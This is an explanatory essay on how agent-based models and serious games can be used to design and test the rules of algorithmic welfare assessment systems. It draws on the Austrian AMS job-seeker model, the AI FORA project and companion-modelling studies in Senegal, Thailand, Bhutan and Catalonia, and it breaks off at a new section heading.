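# Designing the rules of algorithmic decision systems with agent-based models and serious games

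## Algorithmic assessment, agent-based models and serious games

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people, either to make a decision automatically or to advise the official who makes it. Public administrations in many countries now use such systems to decide who receives unemployment benefit, a pension, a kindergarten place or social assistance, and they hope this will make decisions quicker and more objective.

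One method for designing the rules of these systems starts with a game. The players are stakeholders, meaning anyone the system assesses and anyone who works with it, runs it or is responsible for it. They play through a simulation of the assessment and propose changes to its rules. Programmers then write the changes into a computer model of the assessment and run it again, so the players can see what their proposals would do.

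All this work concerns the ruleset, which is the full set of criteria, weights, thresholds and priorities by which a system assesses cases. A criterion is a fact about a person that the system takes into account, such as age or income, and its weight is how much it counts. A threshold is a line that separates one treatment from another. Priorities determine who goes first when there is not enough for everyone. In welfare there is seldom enough, so giving a service to applicants with certain attributes means withholding it from others, as Ahrweiler (2025) argues in *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services*. Any ruleset therefore discriminates on purpose. Societies differ on what grounds it should use and on whom they regard as needy or deserving.

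### A published ruleset: the Austrian job-seeker model

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice or AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would use a statistical model to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, documented the method for Synthesis Forschung, the firm that developed it, and printed one example equation in full. It is a logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each characteristic of a person adds a fixed number to a sum *s* or subtracts one from it, and the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the sum into a probability. "Yes" means at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months. These are some of the weights:

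| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Female | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Home in the least favourable type of district | −0.83 |
| Registered as unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |

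The starting value is for a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling, a steady record of service work and a home in a favourable district. His sum is 0.10 and his chance is 52 per cent. An apprenticeship raises his sum to 0.38 and his chance to 59 per cent.

Two thresholds then sort people into three groups. Anyone above 66 per cent is in the high group. A second equation estimates the chance of 180 days' work within two years, and anyone below 25 per cent is in the low group. Everybody else is in the middle group. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) describe the support planned for each group in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The high group would receive less support, on the assumption that its members find work anyway. The low group would also receive less and would be sent to an outside organisation for supervision. The AMS meant to spend most of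 its training money on the middle group.

A man in his thirties has an apprenticeship, a steady record of service work and one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. If he is Austrian and lives in a favourable district, his sum is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a 71 per cent chance and puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record who also has care duties scores 0.29 lower. Her chance is 65 per cent, so she falls into the middle group and becomes a candidate for the more expensive programmes. The negative weights work in her favour here. If the AMS had drawn the line at 64 per cent, she would also have been in the high group and received less help. For someone close to the 25 per cent line, negative weights in the second equation would instead reduce support.

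A computer estimated the weights in the AMS model from past cases, but people made the other decisions. The AMS answered its critics that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and it had a point about the weights, since nobody decided that being a woman should lower the score by 0.14. However, the AMS and its contractor agreed that 90 days in seven months would count as success. They counted care duties only for women, which the head of the AMS justified by the small effect that such duties have on men's job prospects. They also kept sex, age and citizenship as criteria, drew the two lines and favoured the middle group. Allhutter and colleagues call such decisions "value-laden choices", and the phrase seems fair. Although an estimated weight describes how the labour market has treated people, using it to move a person from one support group to another is a policy decision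 that another agency could have made differently.

Holl and colleagues report that, among job seekers with complete records, 39 per cent of men's cases and 21 per cent of women's fell in the high band at the start of unemployment. They also report that 80 per cent of the predictions in the high band and 85 per cent of those in the low band were correct. However, those two bands held only 36 per cent of the cases, and the documentation gives no accuracy figure for the middle band.

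An outside test gave less favourable results. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) applied the published weights for young adults to 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. The test is approximate because the published equation simplifies the AMS's procedure, whose exact form is not public. About a third of the classifications were wrong. Roughly two thirds of the sample failed to find 90 days' work, so predicting failure for everyone would have been about as accurate. Public criticism had focused on the negative weight for women in the other equation, but the equation for young adults gives women a positive weight (+0.20). The young-adult equation wrongly placed women in the high group more often than men, and those women would have missed support they needed.

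The AMS never took the system beyond a trial. It planned a nationwide launch for the start of 2021, but in August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the project, partly because it found no sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept full authority to override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The news site VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already deleted the data and the development work, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that its head has ruled out a restart.

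The court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the system. The legal defence depended on advisers being free to disagree with the score, which the AMS described to its clients as a second opinion for the adviser. Yet the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* concludes that counselling becomes more efficient only if advisers adopt the computed classification mostly as a matter of routine, so the savings depended on advisers seldom disagreeing with it.

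### Agent-based models

The Austrian equation scores one person at a time and leaves out the queue, the budget and the adviser, all of which affect what a job seeker receives. An agent-based model includes them. It is a computer simulation in which individual agents follow rules and interact, so that a researcher can observe the results for the whole system.

The agents are the units that act, such as applicants and social workers. Each has attributes, like an applicant's age, level of need and weeks spent waiting. The environment is the setting in which agents act, and in a welfare model it may include the number of places or the money available. Interactions are what agents do to one another, as when a social worker interviews an applicant or two applicants compete for one place. Time advances in steps, which modellers often call ticks. At each step, the program applies the rules to every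 agent and records the new state.

A hypothetical office shows why simulating decision rules can be useful. Twelve people apply each week, three of them urgent, and the staff can see ten. Urgent cases go first, and the rest wait in order of arrival. Anyone who has waited ten weeks becomes urgent. The ordinary queue grows by two people a week, and by about week 45 the person at the front has waited ten weeks. From then on, every ordinary case becomes urgent before anyone sees it. Twelve cases a week are urgent but the staff can see only ten, so people who arrive in real distress must wait with the others. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and an official reading them on paper might well miss this result because it comes from the rules in combination.

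Ahrweiler and Gilbert (2026), in *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, prefer agent-based models to purely statistical ones for this reason, and because the rules stay explicit, so that a layperson can question them one by one. Martha Bicket, a modeller at the University of Surrey, writes in the same volume that her team designed its models as simplified objects for people to discuss, not to predict real outcomes. A model of this kind can show that a rule may produce a bottleneck, but it cannot predict how long the queue in a particular town will be next March unless someone has checked it against that town's data.

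### Serious games

A serious game is one that people play for a purpose other than entertainment, such as teaching, collecting data or, in this method, examining and changing a ruleset.

Each player takes a role, which need not be their role in real life, so a benefit claimant can play the social worker. The rules fix what each role may do and know. Play runs in rounds of decisions and consequences. In a welfare game, a round might consist of reading several applicants' stories, scoring them and seeing who gets a place. Afterwards, the players step out of their roles for a debriefing, where they discuss what happened, what seemed unfair and what they would change. Without the debriefing, a game may still be instructive, but the organisers would have to guess why players made their moves.

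Unlike a simulation, a game can bring out those reasons. Much of what experienced staff know is tacit and rarely appears in a manual. A social worker might know, for example, that a family that misses its appointments is often in more trouble than one that keeps them. This knowledge is more likely to come out when a player scores an imaginary family higher than the rules allow and a colleague asks why. Players can also judge whether an outcome is acceptable, which a simulation cannot do.

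A group of people can work through only a limited number of cases in an afternoon, gets tired, and may treat two similar applicants differently without noticing. It also cannot see what its preferred rule would do to ten thousand people. A computer model can apply that rule to all of them identically, then repeat the run with one threshold changed. But the model will apply a bad rule just as consistently, and it leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. This is why the work goes back and forth between the group and the model.

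### The cycle

The method joins game and model in a cycle of five steps, with a sixth that is optional:

1. **Map.** Researchers and people who know the procedure set down how the assessment works at present: who decides, on what information, by which criteria.
2. **Model.** Programmers build an agent-based model that runs the existing rules. These rules are Ruleset 1, and the model that runs them is the baseline model.
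3. **Play.** Stakeholders play a serious game about the assessment and propose changes.
4. **Codify.** The team turns each agreed change from words into an exact rule that a computer can execute. "Give more weight to families with children" has to become a number.
5. **Run again.** The model runs with the changed rules, Ruleset 2, and the stakeholders compare the results with the baseline. If they dislike what they see, they return to the game.
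6. **Train an AI system (optional).** Developers apply the agreed ruleset to artificial records and use the resulting decisions to train a prototype.

Ahrweiler and Gilbert divide the same work into seven steps. These include separate steps for the repeated exchange between game and model, a test on a synthetic population (artificial records that match the statistics of a real population without describing real people), and a final review in which stakeholders judge the prototype's output.

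In the sixth step, a prototype learns from decisions that follow the stakeholders' own rules, whereas such systems usually learn from past cases. Synthesis Forschung, for example, estimated the Austrian weights from what had happened to earlier job seekers, so old inequalities in hiring passed into the scores. Using the stakeholders' rules keeps past decisions out of the training labels, but it does not ensure that the rules are good. The approach suits questions that a group can reasonably decide, such as whether disability should count for more than age when places are short, better than questions of fact, such as how likely a 50-year-old is to find a job.

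### AI FORA

The main attempt to carry out this cycle for AI is AI FORA ("Artificial Intelligence for Assessment"), an international project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation and coordinated by Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz. It began during the COVID-19 pandemic and brought together social scientists and computer scientists. AI FORA's *Research Design* outlines plans for case studies in Germany, Estonia, the United States, China and India. Its approach is companion modelling, an older practice in which researchers and stakeholders build models together.

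The project eventually studied nine countries, adding Spain, Iran, Nigeria and Ukraine to its original plan. Its 2025 volume describes how welfare assessment works in each. The 2026 volume presents agent-based models for Spain, Germany, Estonia, Iran and India, on subjects from asylum decisions to food rations. Stakeholders played serious games in two of these countries, about the scoring of social needs in Catalonia, Spain, and about services for the unemployed in Estonia, but only the Spanish team completed every step of the project.

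## Origins in companion modelling and participatory simulation

AI FORA borrowed its approach from researchers who study shared water, land and forests. A group of them set out the first components of companion modelling in 1996 (Bousquet, Etienne and D'Aquino, 2014). When many people depend on the same stream or pasture, its management usually emerges from their dealings with one another, so the group built models for those people to argue over.

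Participatory simulation is a separate practice with roots in the classroom. People play some or all of the agents in a simulation and see the combined effect of their actions. Szczepanska, Antosz and colleagues (2022), in *GAM on! Six ways to explore social complexity*, draw on earlier reviews to distinguish it from companion modelling. In companion modelling, stakeholders help to design the model. In participatory simulation, the organisers record every decision, but the players cannot change the model's rules. The cycle for AI systems is meant to change rules, so it is closer to companion modelling, although participatory simulation provides a better record of what players do.

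### SHADOC: an irrigation model turned into a game

The irrigation schemes that rice farmers depend on in the Senegal River valley were less than thirty years old at the turn of the century and had produced disappointing results. In *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems*, Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001) suspected that poor coordination among farmers was partly to blame. They used SHADOC, an agent-based model of a typical scheme, to test this.

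In SHADOC, a pumping station feeds a main canal, which supplies five smaller watercourses lined with plots. Each open plot receives twice as much water as the next one downstream, so the fifth gets a sixteenth of what the first gets. Every simulated farmer belongs to groups that manage water, credit and pumping. He also has a social status, a circle of friends and a goal that determines how much he values his plot relative to other work.

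At the start of a season, farmers look for credit. Those who can afford to plant ask the pumping group for the right to water, then sow and irrigate when they are at their plots and water is available. After the harvest, they repay their loans if they are able and willing. Anyone dissatisfied with the season copies all the rules of someone who did better. The researchers used the model to sort combinations of collective rules and individual behaviour by how viable they left the scheme.

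Farmers could not check the model because few had the time or training to read its code. Barreteau and his co-authors therefore turned it into a role-playing game. A faithful copy would have needed about sixty players making similar choices more than a hundred times, so they cut the five watercourses to two and reduced a season to about eight turns. Each player drew three cards at random, which determined how they would behave.

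The game took place in two rooms, one with tables for the villages and the other with a board showing the plots and their water. At each turn, a player drew another card that determined whether they could go to the board and open or close a plot. Players who stayed in the village could not see the water, just as a farmer busy elsewhere cannot. The group also chose players to run the pump, share out the water and handle credit. The researchers then wrote a smaller program, ShadocLight, with the same rules as the game, so that people who had played could follow what the computer was doing.

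The team held the first session with a federation of village associations and dropped a few rules that its members considered unimportant. In later sessions, farmers on the schemes found the representation satisfactory. Some insisted that the team wipe the board before leaving so that people from other villages could not see how the farmers behaved. These half-day sessions never got past the second season, so the farmers could judge the model's assumptions but not its results over several years.

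Ten players from different parts of the valley, including farmers, advisers and people who ran irrigation associations, attended a three-day workshop in October 1999. They challenged the model more strongly, especially on social status. They refused outright to accept caste as a factor in irrigation, but agreed that other hierarchies had the same effect on who lent money and labour to whom. The researchers replaced caste with a general idea of rank, which the person running the game could illustrate with examples that suited the audience.

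Barreteau and colleagues did not fully trust this correction. The players had never met, a presidential election was approaching, and castes officially did not exist. The players also tended to choose characters who worked hard and paid their debts, which the researchers knew was not always realistic. A player's correction may therefore describe how things work, or only what the player is willing to say in public. The same difficulty would arise if a social worker played in front of her manager, and the researchers repeat earlier game designers' warning against mixing superiors and subordinates.

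Workshop participants gave the game and the model a local name meaning roughly "irrigator's overnight bag", and several players asked to take the game home. By 2001, nobody had used the game to settle a real question on an irrigation scheme. Farmers had corrected a description of their irrigation system but had not yet used the model to redesign the system's rules.

### The 2003 charter

Twelve researchers, including economists, sociologists, ecologists and a lawyer, set out their shared position in Barreteau and his co-signatories' *Our Companion Modelling Approach* (2003). They committed themselves to four things:

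- They would expose every assumption behind a model to refutation in the field and expect to discard it.
- They would use procedures that bring hidden assumptions into the open.
- They would consider the effects of their work on the people concerned from the first steps, and monitor them.
- They would pay particular attention to validation, because no general theory of how to validate such models exists.

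Researchers therefore alternate between the field and the model, and may produce a family of models, since a new question can require an entirely new one. The signatories distinguish between understanding a complex situation and supporting a collective decision about it. When supporting a decision, they hold, researchers should improve how people decide rather than look for the best solution. They treat the scientific view as one among several.

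This position protects villagers from experts who arrive with an answer, but it is not enough for judging rules, because people can follow an open and fair process and still agree on a rule that ruins some of them. A simulation is useful partly because it may reveal such harm before anyone adopts the rule.

The charter also limits companion modelling to the stage before the technical decision. The signatories leave quantitative questions, such as the size of a new canal, to other kinds of expertise.

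Some of the group went on to address regulation. D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003) let participants in Senegal design their own games. They describe how, through successive games and models, the participants first reached a shared view, then explored the consequences of collective choices, tested ways of regulating them, and finally worked on enforcement.

### Participatory simulation and the recording of play

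Mitchel Resnick and Uri Wilensky published a paper in 1998 on using role-play to teach students about complex systems. *Agent-Based Participatory Simulations* (Guyot and Honiden, 2006) traces to their work an exercise in which students wear electronic tags that pass a virtual virus by infrared and light up to show symptoms, and the class then works out how the virus spread. Wilensky and Walter Stroup later developed HubNet, which works with the modelling program NetLogo and lets each student control one agent in a shared simulation from a separate device. In one exercise, each student controls a traffic light in a simulated town. These exercises teach students how individual actions produce a collective result, and students don't need to change the underlying model to learn this.

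Guyot and Honiden adapted the idea for research. They ran eleven simulations based on three models: a puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar, a coffee market in the Mexican state of Veracruz, and the use of a shared natural resource. Each participant controlled one agent from a computer and interacted with the others only through it. The program recorded every action and message.

The organisers offered participants small actions, such as sending money, coffee or a text message, which they could combine as they liked, rather than a menu of complete strategies. In the coffee simulation, the researchers had expected producers who were short of stock to form coalitions. Some participants became traders instead, which proved more efficient than the coalitions. The researchers would have missed this possibility if the menu had been limited to joining or refusing a coalition.

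The recordings matter because people do not reliably describe their own behaviour. Guyot and Honiden cite earlier work in which computer science students programmed their own strategies, and the programs resembled an ideal or a theory more than what the students had actually done. Stakeholders may also refuse to admit to behaviour when much depends on it. With a recording, the organisers could tell a participant exactly what he had done and ask him to comment.

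In some simulations an assistant program also suggested moves and asked for a reason whenever the participant ignored one. Guyot and Honiden found that participants explained their strategies better afterwards, although they give no measurements. They consider their method better than separate games and models because everything people do is already in a form that a program can use. A drawback is that participants must type their negotiations, and a social worker might explain a difficult judgement more freely face to face. The researchers preferred to hold the debriefing with everyone in one room.

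### Credit rules in a Thai village

*Multi-Agent Simulations to Explore Rules for Rural Credit* (Barnaud, Bousquet and Trebuil, 2008) is the closest precedent for rule design for AI systems. It studied loans in Mae Salaep, a highland village of the Akha ethnic minority in northern Thailand. Lowlanders feared soil erosion from the village's fields, so its farmers risked further restrictions on their land. In a first cycle of games and models, the villagers agreed to plant more perennial crops such as lychee and tea, which protect the soil and bring in a steadier income. They also pointed out that only better-off households could afford to do so, and asked the researchers for a second cycle on this problem.

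The obstacle was credit. Since 2002 a government fund had offered fairly large interest-free loans, but borrowers had to repay them within a year. Perennial crops take longer to produce anything, so only households with other money could use the fund. Poorer households borrowed from acquaintances without interest, took small loans from a village fund or went to usurers.

The researchers held a three-day workshop in the village school. On the first day, twelve villagers played farmers with different amounts of land, labour and money over six farming years. The game reproduced the unequal access to credit, which the players agreed was a real problem, and they began to discuss remedies. An old man suggested that poor households should get to know more people, including some wealthy farmers who could lend to them. Younger players wanted to open the government fund to poor farmers and give borrowers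 three years to repay.

On the second day the researchers interviewed the players about what they had done and what the game had got wrong. Most found it realistic, but the players asked the researchers to adjust the income from work outside the village, among other things. The team revised the computer model, and on the third day the villagers used it to simulate their own proposals over fifteen years.

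The model contained three small farms, six medium-sized ones and three large ones, matching the mix in the village. Each year, a farmer short of cash tried to borrow from the government fund, then from acquaintances, then from the village fund and finally from a usurer. He planted rice for his family first, and invested in perennial crops only if he had cash left after meeting basic needs. A farmer who could not clear a debt to a usurer for three years in a row had to sell his land and leave.

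After the workshop, the researchers improved the model further and used it to compare six sets of rules, running each twenty times. The loans below are in thousands of baht (40 baht was then about one US dollar).

| Scenario | Time to repay | Government loan per small / medium / large farm | Circles of acquaintances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (existing rules) | 1 year | 0 / 10 / 20 | Small | Almost half of the small farms go bankrupt |
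| 2 | 1 year | 0 / 10 / 20 | Broad | Fewer bankruptcies, but small farms plant no more perennials |
| 3 | 1 year | 5 / 8 / 19 | Small | Small farms plant hardly any more perennials |
| 4 | 3 years | 0 / 30 / 54 | Small | Medium and large farms plant more |
| 5 | 3 years | 12 / 18 / 54 | Small | All farms plant more, and under 15% of small farms go bankrupt |
| 6 | 3 years | 12 / 18 / 54 | Broad | No small farm goes bankrupt |

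The old man and the younger players had proposed remedies for different problems. Wider circles of acquaintances protected poor households from ruin but did not help them plant, because farmers in the model asked acquaintances for money only when they urgently needed it. Longer government loans paid for the crops. Opening the fund without extending the loan term did little to help the poor.

The percentages make these results look more secure than they are. With three small farms in each of twenty runs, about thirty of sixty farms went bankrupt in one case and fewer than nine in the other. The difference is large, but the researchers had replaced random crop prices with a fixed series to make the scenarios easier to compare. The benefit of broad circles also depends on the assumption that any farmer with enough cash will lend to an acquaintance who asks. A wealthy household might be less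 willing to lend to a poor one that it knew only because of a new village scheme.

The villagers proposed the direction of the change, but the researchers chose the amounts. They tried to keep the total budget roughly constant and to set loans that farmers could usually repay. They funded small farms' access to three-year loans by cutting medium-sized farms' loans from 30,000 baht to 18,000, and left large farms' loans at 54,000. Another division was surely possible, and the owners of medium-sized farms might have objected to this one.

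The workshop did not lead to a new loan rule. Only the government could change the repayment term, and villagers told the researchers that many rural communities had already asked for a three-year term. One villager said the tools would help them adapt if the government agreed. Others said the exercise had helped them to "think ahead" and "think together". As plantations spread, water ran short, and the villagers requested a third cycle on irrigation. *Dealing with power games in a companion modelling process* concerns an irrigation problem in an Akha community in the same region, where researchers paid special attention to less influential participants.

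### An agreement on irrigation in Bhutan

In Lingmuteychu, a catchment in the Bhutanese highlands, the players did control the rule in dispute. A fifth of Bhutan's farming households name access to irrigation as a major constraint, according to the magazine Rice Today. By custom, the upstream village of Limbukha began releasing water to the villages below on the tenth day of the fifth lunar month. This was late for Dompola and five other villages that needed to transplant their rice, and fights broke out every year.

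In *Companion Modeling, Conflict Resolution, and Institution Building*, Gurung, Bousquet and Trebuil (2006) began with a role-playing game that let villagers check the researchers' assumptions. They then translated the game into an agent-based model, which they used to explore other arrangements. A second model helped the villagers create an institution for managing the catchment.

The villages agreed that Limbukha would release the water five days earlier. CPWF's *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*, an account by the research programme behind the project, adds that Limbukha's farmers at first refused. They acknowledged that everyone had settled the matter but said a signed legal agreement should have come first. Around the end of 2005, the seven villages formed a committee to supervise the catchment, and five more villages joined later. The committee has overseen the protection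 of springs, the repair of an abandoned channel and the building of ponds.

This result is more tangible than the Thai study's, but the programme is reporting its own success and gives no count of disputes or late harvests before and after. Limbukha's refusal also shows that an agreement may settle little. The players had agreed to change the rule, but it took further work to make the upstream farmers follow it.

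### Six ways of combining games and models

Szczepanska and colleagues reviewed 52 papers from 2001 to 2020 that combined games with agent-based models. More than half of the papers were about natural resources. The reviewers classified the designs by whether the game or the model came first, whether both represented the same features of the real situation, and whether one depended on the other. The design names below are plain-language versions of theirs.

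| Design | How the parts fit together | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Game, then matching model | Players' knowledge provides the plan for the model | Exploring scenarios with stakeholders |
| Game, then model of the play | The model represents what players did in the game | Analysing group behaviour or improving the game |
| Model, then matching game | Researchers turn an existing model into a game | Checking and correcting the model |
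| Model, then separate game | The game is an experiment on how people behave | Making the agents more realistic |
| Game with a model inside | The model calculates the effects of each turn | Showing players the consequences of their moves |
| Game and model in one program | Players act inside the simulation | Supporting decisions, among other uses |

Researchers turned the SHADOC model into a matching game. In Bhutan, researchers started with a game and then built a matching model, while Guyot and Honiden combined the game and the model in one program. The cycle for AI systems combines the SHADOC and Bhutan sequences, going from the baseline model to a game and then to a revised model.

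In designs that pair a game with a matching model, players mainly contribute knowledge of how a system works. In the AI cycle, the organisers also ask them how it should work. A social worker who says "we don't do it like that" is correcting Ruleset 1, the current rules, whereas "we shouldn't do it like that" is a proposal for Ruleset 2. The organisers must keep such remarks apart, because otherwise proposed changes will end up in the baseline and nobody will be able to see what they achieved. This may be difficult in practice. When the players in Senegal rejected caste, they may have been describing their irrigation schemes as they were or as they thought they should be.

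A game with a model inside could also work in the AI cycle, for example by showing players after each round how the waiting list had grown. Putting everything into one program suits the cycle less well. The cycle depends on players doing unexpected things, such as altering the rules or inventing their own, and Szczepanska and colleagues point out that a single program makes this harder.

### From villagers' own rules to rules for others

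The villages of Lingmuteychu agreed on a date that they would have to live with themselves. If it turned out badly, they would know by the end of the season and could meet again. A welfare agency applies its ruleset to people who took no part in designing it, including some who do not yet know that they will need help. Twelve players could represent the farms of Mae Salaep in roughly the right proportions, but twelve claimants cannot do the same for a city. They may also propose a rule that burdens people who are not there to object.

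Villagers do not always control their own rules either, as the Thai loans showed. A water-management game on Tarawa, in the Pacific state of Kiribati, ran into a similar difficulty. *Companion modelling approach* reports that the game sessions were successful, but that contradictory government positions then undermined the whole process. Players who represented the government had to respect constraints that the others had treated as external to the negotiation. Welfare agencies are normally in this position, since law and budgets bind them before play begins. Organisers therefore need to tell players which parts of the ruleset the agency can change, and find out beforehand whether it is willing to change them.

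An algorithmic decision system also requires more precision than companion modelling set out to provide. Barnaud and colleagues wanted villagers to treat the simulations as a support for discussion, not as numerical predictions. Neighbours who share a stream can leave a rule somewhat vague and discuss awkward cases as they arise, but software needs an exact weight and threshold for every case, including those that none of the players thought of.

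## Mapping an assessment procedure and building the first model

Before anyone can change an assessment procedure, someone has to write down how it works now, precisely enough for a computer to run it. Martha Bicket points out in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume that these procedures may be poorly documented and may depend on subjective value judgements. Her team at Surrey, which designed the models for AI FORA's Spanish, Estonian and German cases, had to turn each procedure into Ruleset 1 and then into a baseline model.

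### From flowchart to program

Each case began with an online mapping workshop. Bicket's team met the researchers who had studied the procedure in that country, along with colleagues from Mainz, and together they drew a flowchart of the procedure in a shared web tool called PRSM. The country's researchers named the main agency responsible, explained how it made its assessments and suggested which attributes of applicants might matter. The group also aimed to produce a provisional ruleset and a list of attributes.

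Comparing these three documents helps to find gaps in them. If the ruleset gives priority to disabled applicants but the list of attributes omits disability, the program cannot apply the rule. If the flowchart has a branch marked "urgent" but the ruleset doesn't define urgency, someone has to go back and ask what it means.

The group also needs to know what kind of judgement the procedure makes. Ahrweiler distinguishes checking whether an applicant is eligible now from estimating how likely someone is to need a service later. A risk estimate also needs a rule for what the agency does with the number, such as the two thresholds used in Austria.

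The modellers next wrote a specification covering the main actors, the rules for their interactions and the settings of their environment, and the country's researchers commented on it. The modellers then programmed a first draft of the model in NetLogo and revised it with the same researchers before using it to design a serious game. In Spain, this work lasted from October 2022 to April 2023.

No one on Bicket's list of workshop participants attended as a social worker or claimant. The researchers brought knowledge from their fieldwork, but the first flowchart still relied on second-hand accounts. *Policy Modeling meets Policy Practice* (Luque Capellas and Wurster, 2024) quotes a stricter principle from two simulation researchers, Thomas Clemen and Andreas Tolk: "No model should be done without the modeled!" In Catalonia, discussions with stakeholders revealed only later that social workers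 routinely used criteria missing from the official assessment tool.

In Estonia, the Unemployment Insurance Fund uses a system called OTT to assess how much career counselling a job seeker needs, but the modellers could find few details of how it works. Bicket concludes that, partly for this reason, the Estonian game and model had limited practical value. Without the real Ruleset 1, a team can still practise the method, but it cannot tell an agency how a proposed change would differ from what the agency does now.

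Writing the program is a way of investigating the procedure. At a workshop summarised by Luque Capellas and Wurster, Petra Ahrweiler, who led AI FORA, said that a team discovers more while building a model than after it is running. This is plausible, because software rules have to be exact. At the same event, Ryan Riccucci of US Customs and Border Protection warned that people must share an understanding of the words they use. The word "need" caused this problem in Spain, where the team separated ordinary need from critical need while revising the model, so that the model could represent the consequences of going without support.

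### The Spanish baseline model

The Spanish model is based on the SSM-Cat, the Catalan version of the Self-Sufficiency Matrix, which social workers use to score a person's situation on 13 dimensions. The Catalan government adapted it from Dutch and American versions with the help of municipal associations and professional bodies for social workers and social educators. Municipalities have used it experimentally. It is meant to reduce individual discretion and make the distribution of services comparable across municipalities.

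Sabater, López and colleagues describe the model in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume. They reduced the 13 dimensions to six categories: household income, accommodation, employment and training, mental health, physical health, and number of dependants. Each applicant has a score from 1 to 5 in every category, so the total lies between 6 and 30. The simulation has 20 applicants and five clerks and runs for up to 100 rounds. A round works like this:

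1. Applicants who score 1 or 2 in all six categories count as self-sufficient and stay at home. The program sends the others to clerks at random.
2. The clerks assess them by the ruleset.
3. The program pays successful applicants in order of severity, starting with the highest total. Each receives an amount equal to their total, until the budget runs out.
4. If an applicant receives support, one category falls by a point. If not, one category rises by a point, and so does every category that already stands at 4 or more.
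5. Each applicant also has a 10 per cent chance that one category rises by a point and a 10 per cent chance that one falls.
6. If anyone's total has reached the threshold for critical need, this cuts into the next round's budget without improving that person's scores. The run ends early if a round begins with no money.

In their published description, Sabater and colleagues mistakenly label a score of 5 "high self-sufficiency". Under their own rules, a self-sufficient person has low scores, support lowers a score, and the applicant with the highest total is first in the queue, so a 5 must mean high need. The label may have come from the matrix, which measures self-sufficiency, whereas the model measures need. A programmer who scored applicants according to the label but kept the order of payment would pay the best-off applicants first.

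### One round with four applicants

Suppose the budget is 50 and four applicants have passed the clerks' assessment. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the chance events and assume the one extra worsening always falls on a category below 4.

| Applicant | Scores | Total | Payment | Total after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
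| C | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 15 | 0 | 17 |
| D | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |

A and B together cost 48, which leaves the agency 2, too little to pay for C. A and B each improve by one point. C worsens by two, because the 4 becomes a 5 and another category also rises. D has no category at 4 or above and worsens by only one. The group's total need therefore rises from 75 to 76.

It could have helped B, C and D instead, at a total cost of 49. Their need scores would have fallen to 21, 14 and 11, while A's would have risen to 29, since no category can go above 5. Total need would have been 75, one point lower than under the existing rule, but A, the person in the worst situation, would have been close to the maximum. Sabater and colleagues gave the clerks in their game the aim of maximising applicants' total well-being. Paying in order of severity doesn't always achieve this, but many people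 would still prefer it.

The rule also makes people with moderate problems wait until they have severe ones. If the budget stays at 50 and the extra worsening always falls on the highest category below 4, C receives nothing for three rounds. By the fourth round, C's total has reached 20 and overtaken B's, so C gets support, which now costs 20 instead of 15.

If critical cases reduce the next budget, a budget that is only slightly too small can keep shrinking until the run ends. Suppose the threshold is 25 and each critical case takes 5 from the next budget. A's need is still 25 after receiving support, so the next budget is 45. Supporting A now costs 25, which leaves 20, but B needs 21. B goes without support, and its need rises to 25 or 26, depending on which category improved in the first round. B is now critical too, so the following budget will also be smaller.

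Some details remain open even in this small model. With a budget of 60, 12 would be left after paying A and B. C needs 15, but D needs only 12. Sabater and colleagues write that payments continue until the budget is used up, which doesn't settle whether the agency skips C and pays D, gives C a partial payment or keeps the money. The programmer has to choose, and that choice determines who gets help.

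The team also distributed budgets unevenly among agents to reflect differences between municipalities. If every desk has its own budget, an applicant's chance of support depends a good deal on which desk they happen to go to. Suppose A and B go to a desk with 30 and C and D to a desk with 20. The first desk can pay only for A and the second only for C. Although both clerks have followed the same rule, C receives support with a total of 15, while B, with 22, does not.

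### What the Spanish model assumes

Two of the six scores are relative. The program ranks applicants by income and by number of dependants, then gives them a score from 1 to 5 for their place in each ranking. If everyone's income fell by a third, the income scores would stay the same. An applicant could also score higher because better-off people had applied. This may be acceptable when a fixed group competes for a fixed budget, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a family can pay its rent.

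The update rules are also crude. If the one category that improves is the number of dependants, the score falls even though the applicant has as many children as before. The timescale is unrealistic too. A round represents one day, and an applicant without support worsens by at least one point per round, so D would go from a total of 12 to the maximum of 30 in 18 days or less. The "day" is better understood as one turn of the procedure.

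A supported applicant improves by one point, while an unsupported one usually worsens by one or more. Chance events aside, total need will therefore tend to grow whenever fewer than half of the people at the desks receive money. If total need rises over 100 rounds, the rise is partly due to the update rule and is weak evidence of how quickly people in Catalonia actually deteriorate. The model is more useful for comparing two rulesets with the same applicants, budget and update rule. Even then, a different assumption about deterioration could change which ruleset does better.

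If all five clerks apply one ruleset, differences in how people interpret the scores can appear only in the game.

Despite these simplifications, the model addresses a clear question: who gets a limited amount of money, and what happens to everyone else? Nearly every rule bears on that question, and a group of social workers could learn all the rules in a few minutes.

### The German asylum model

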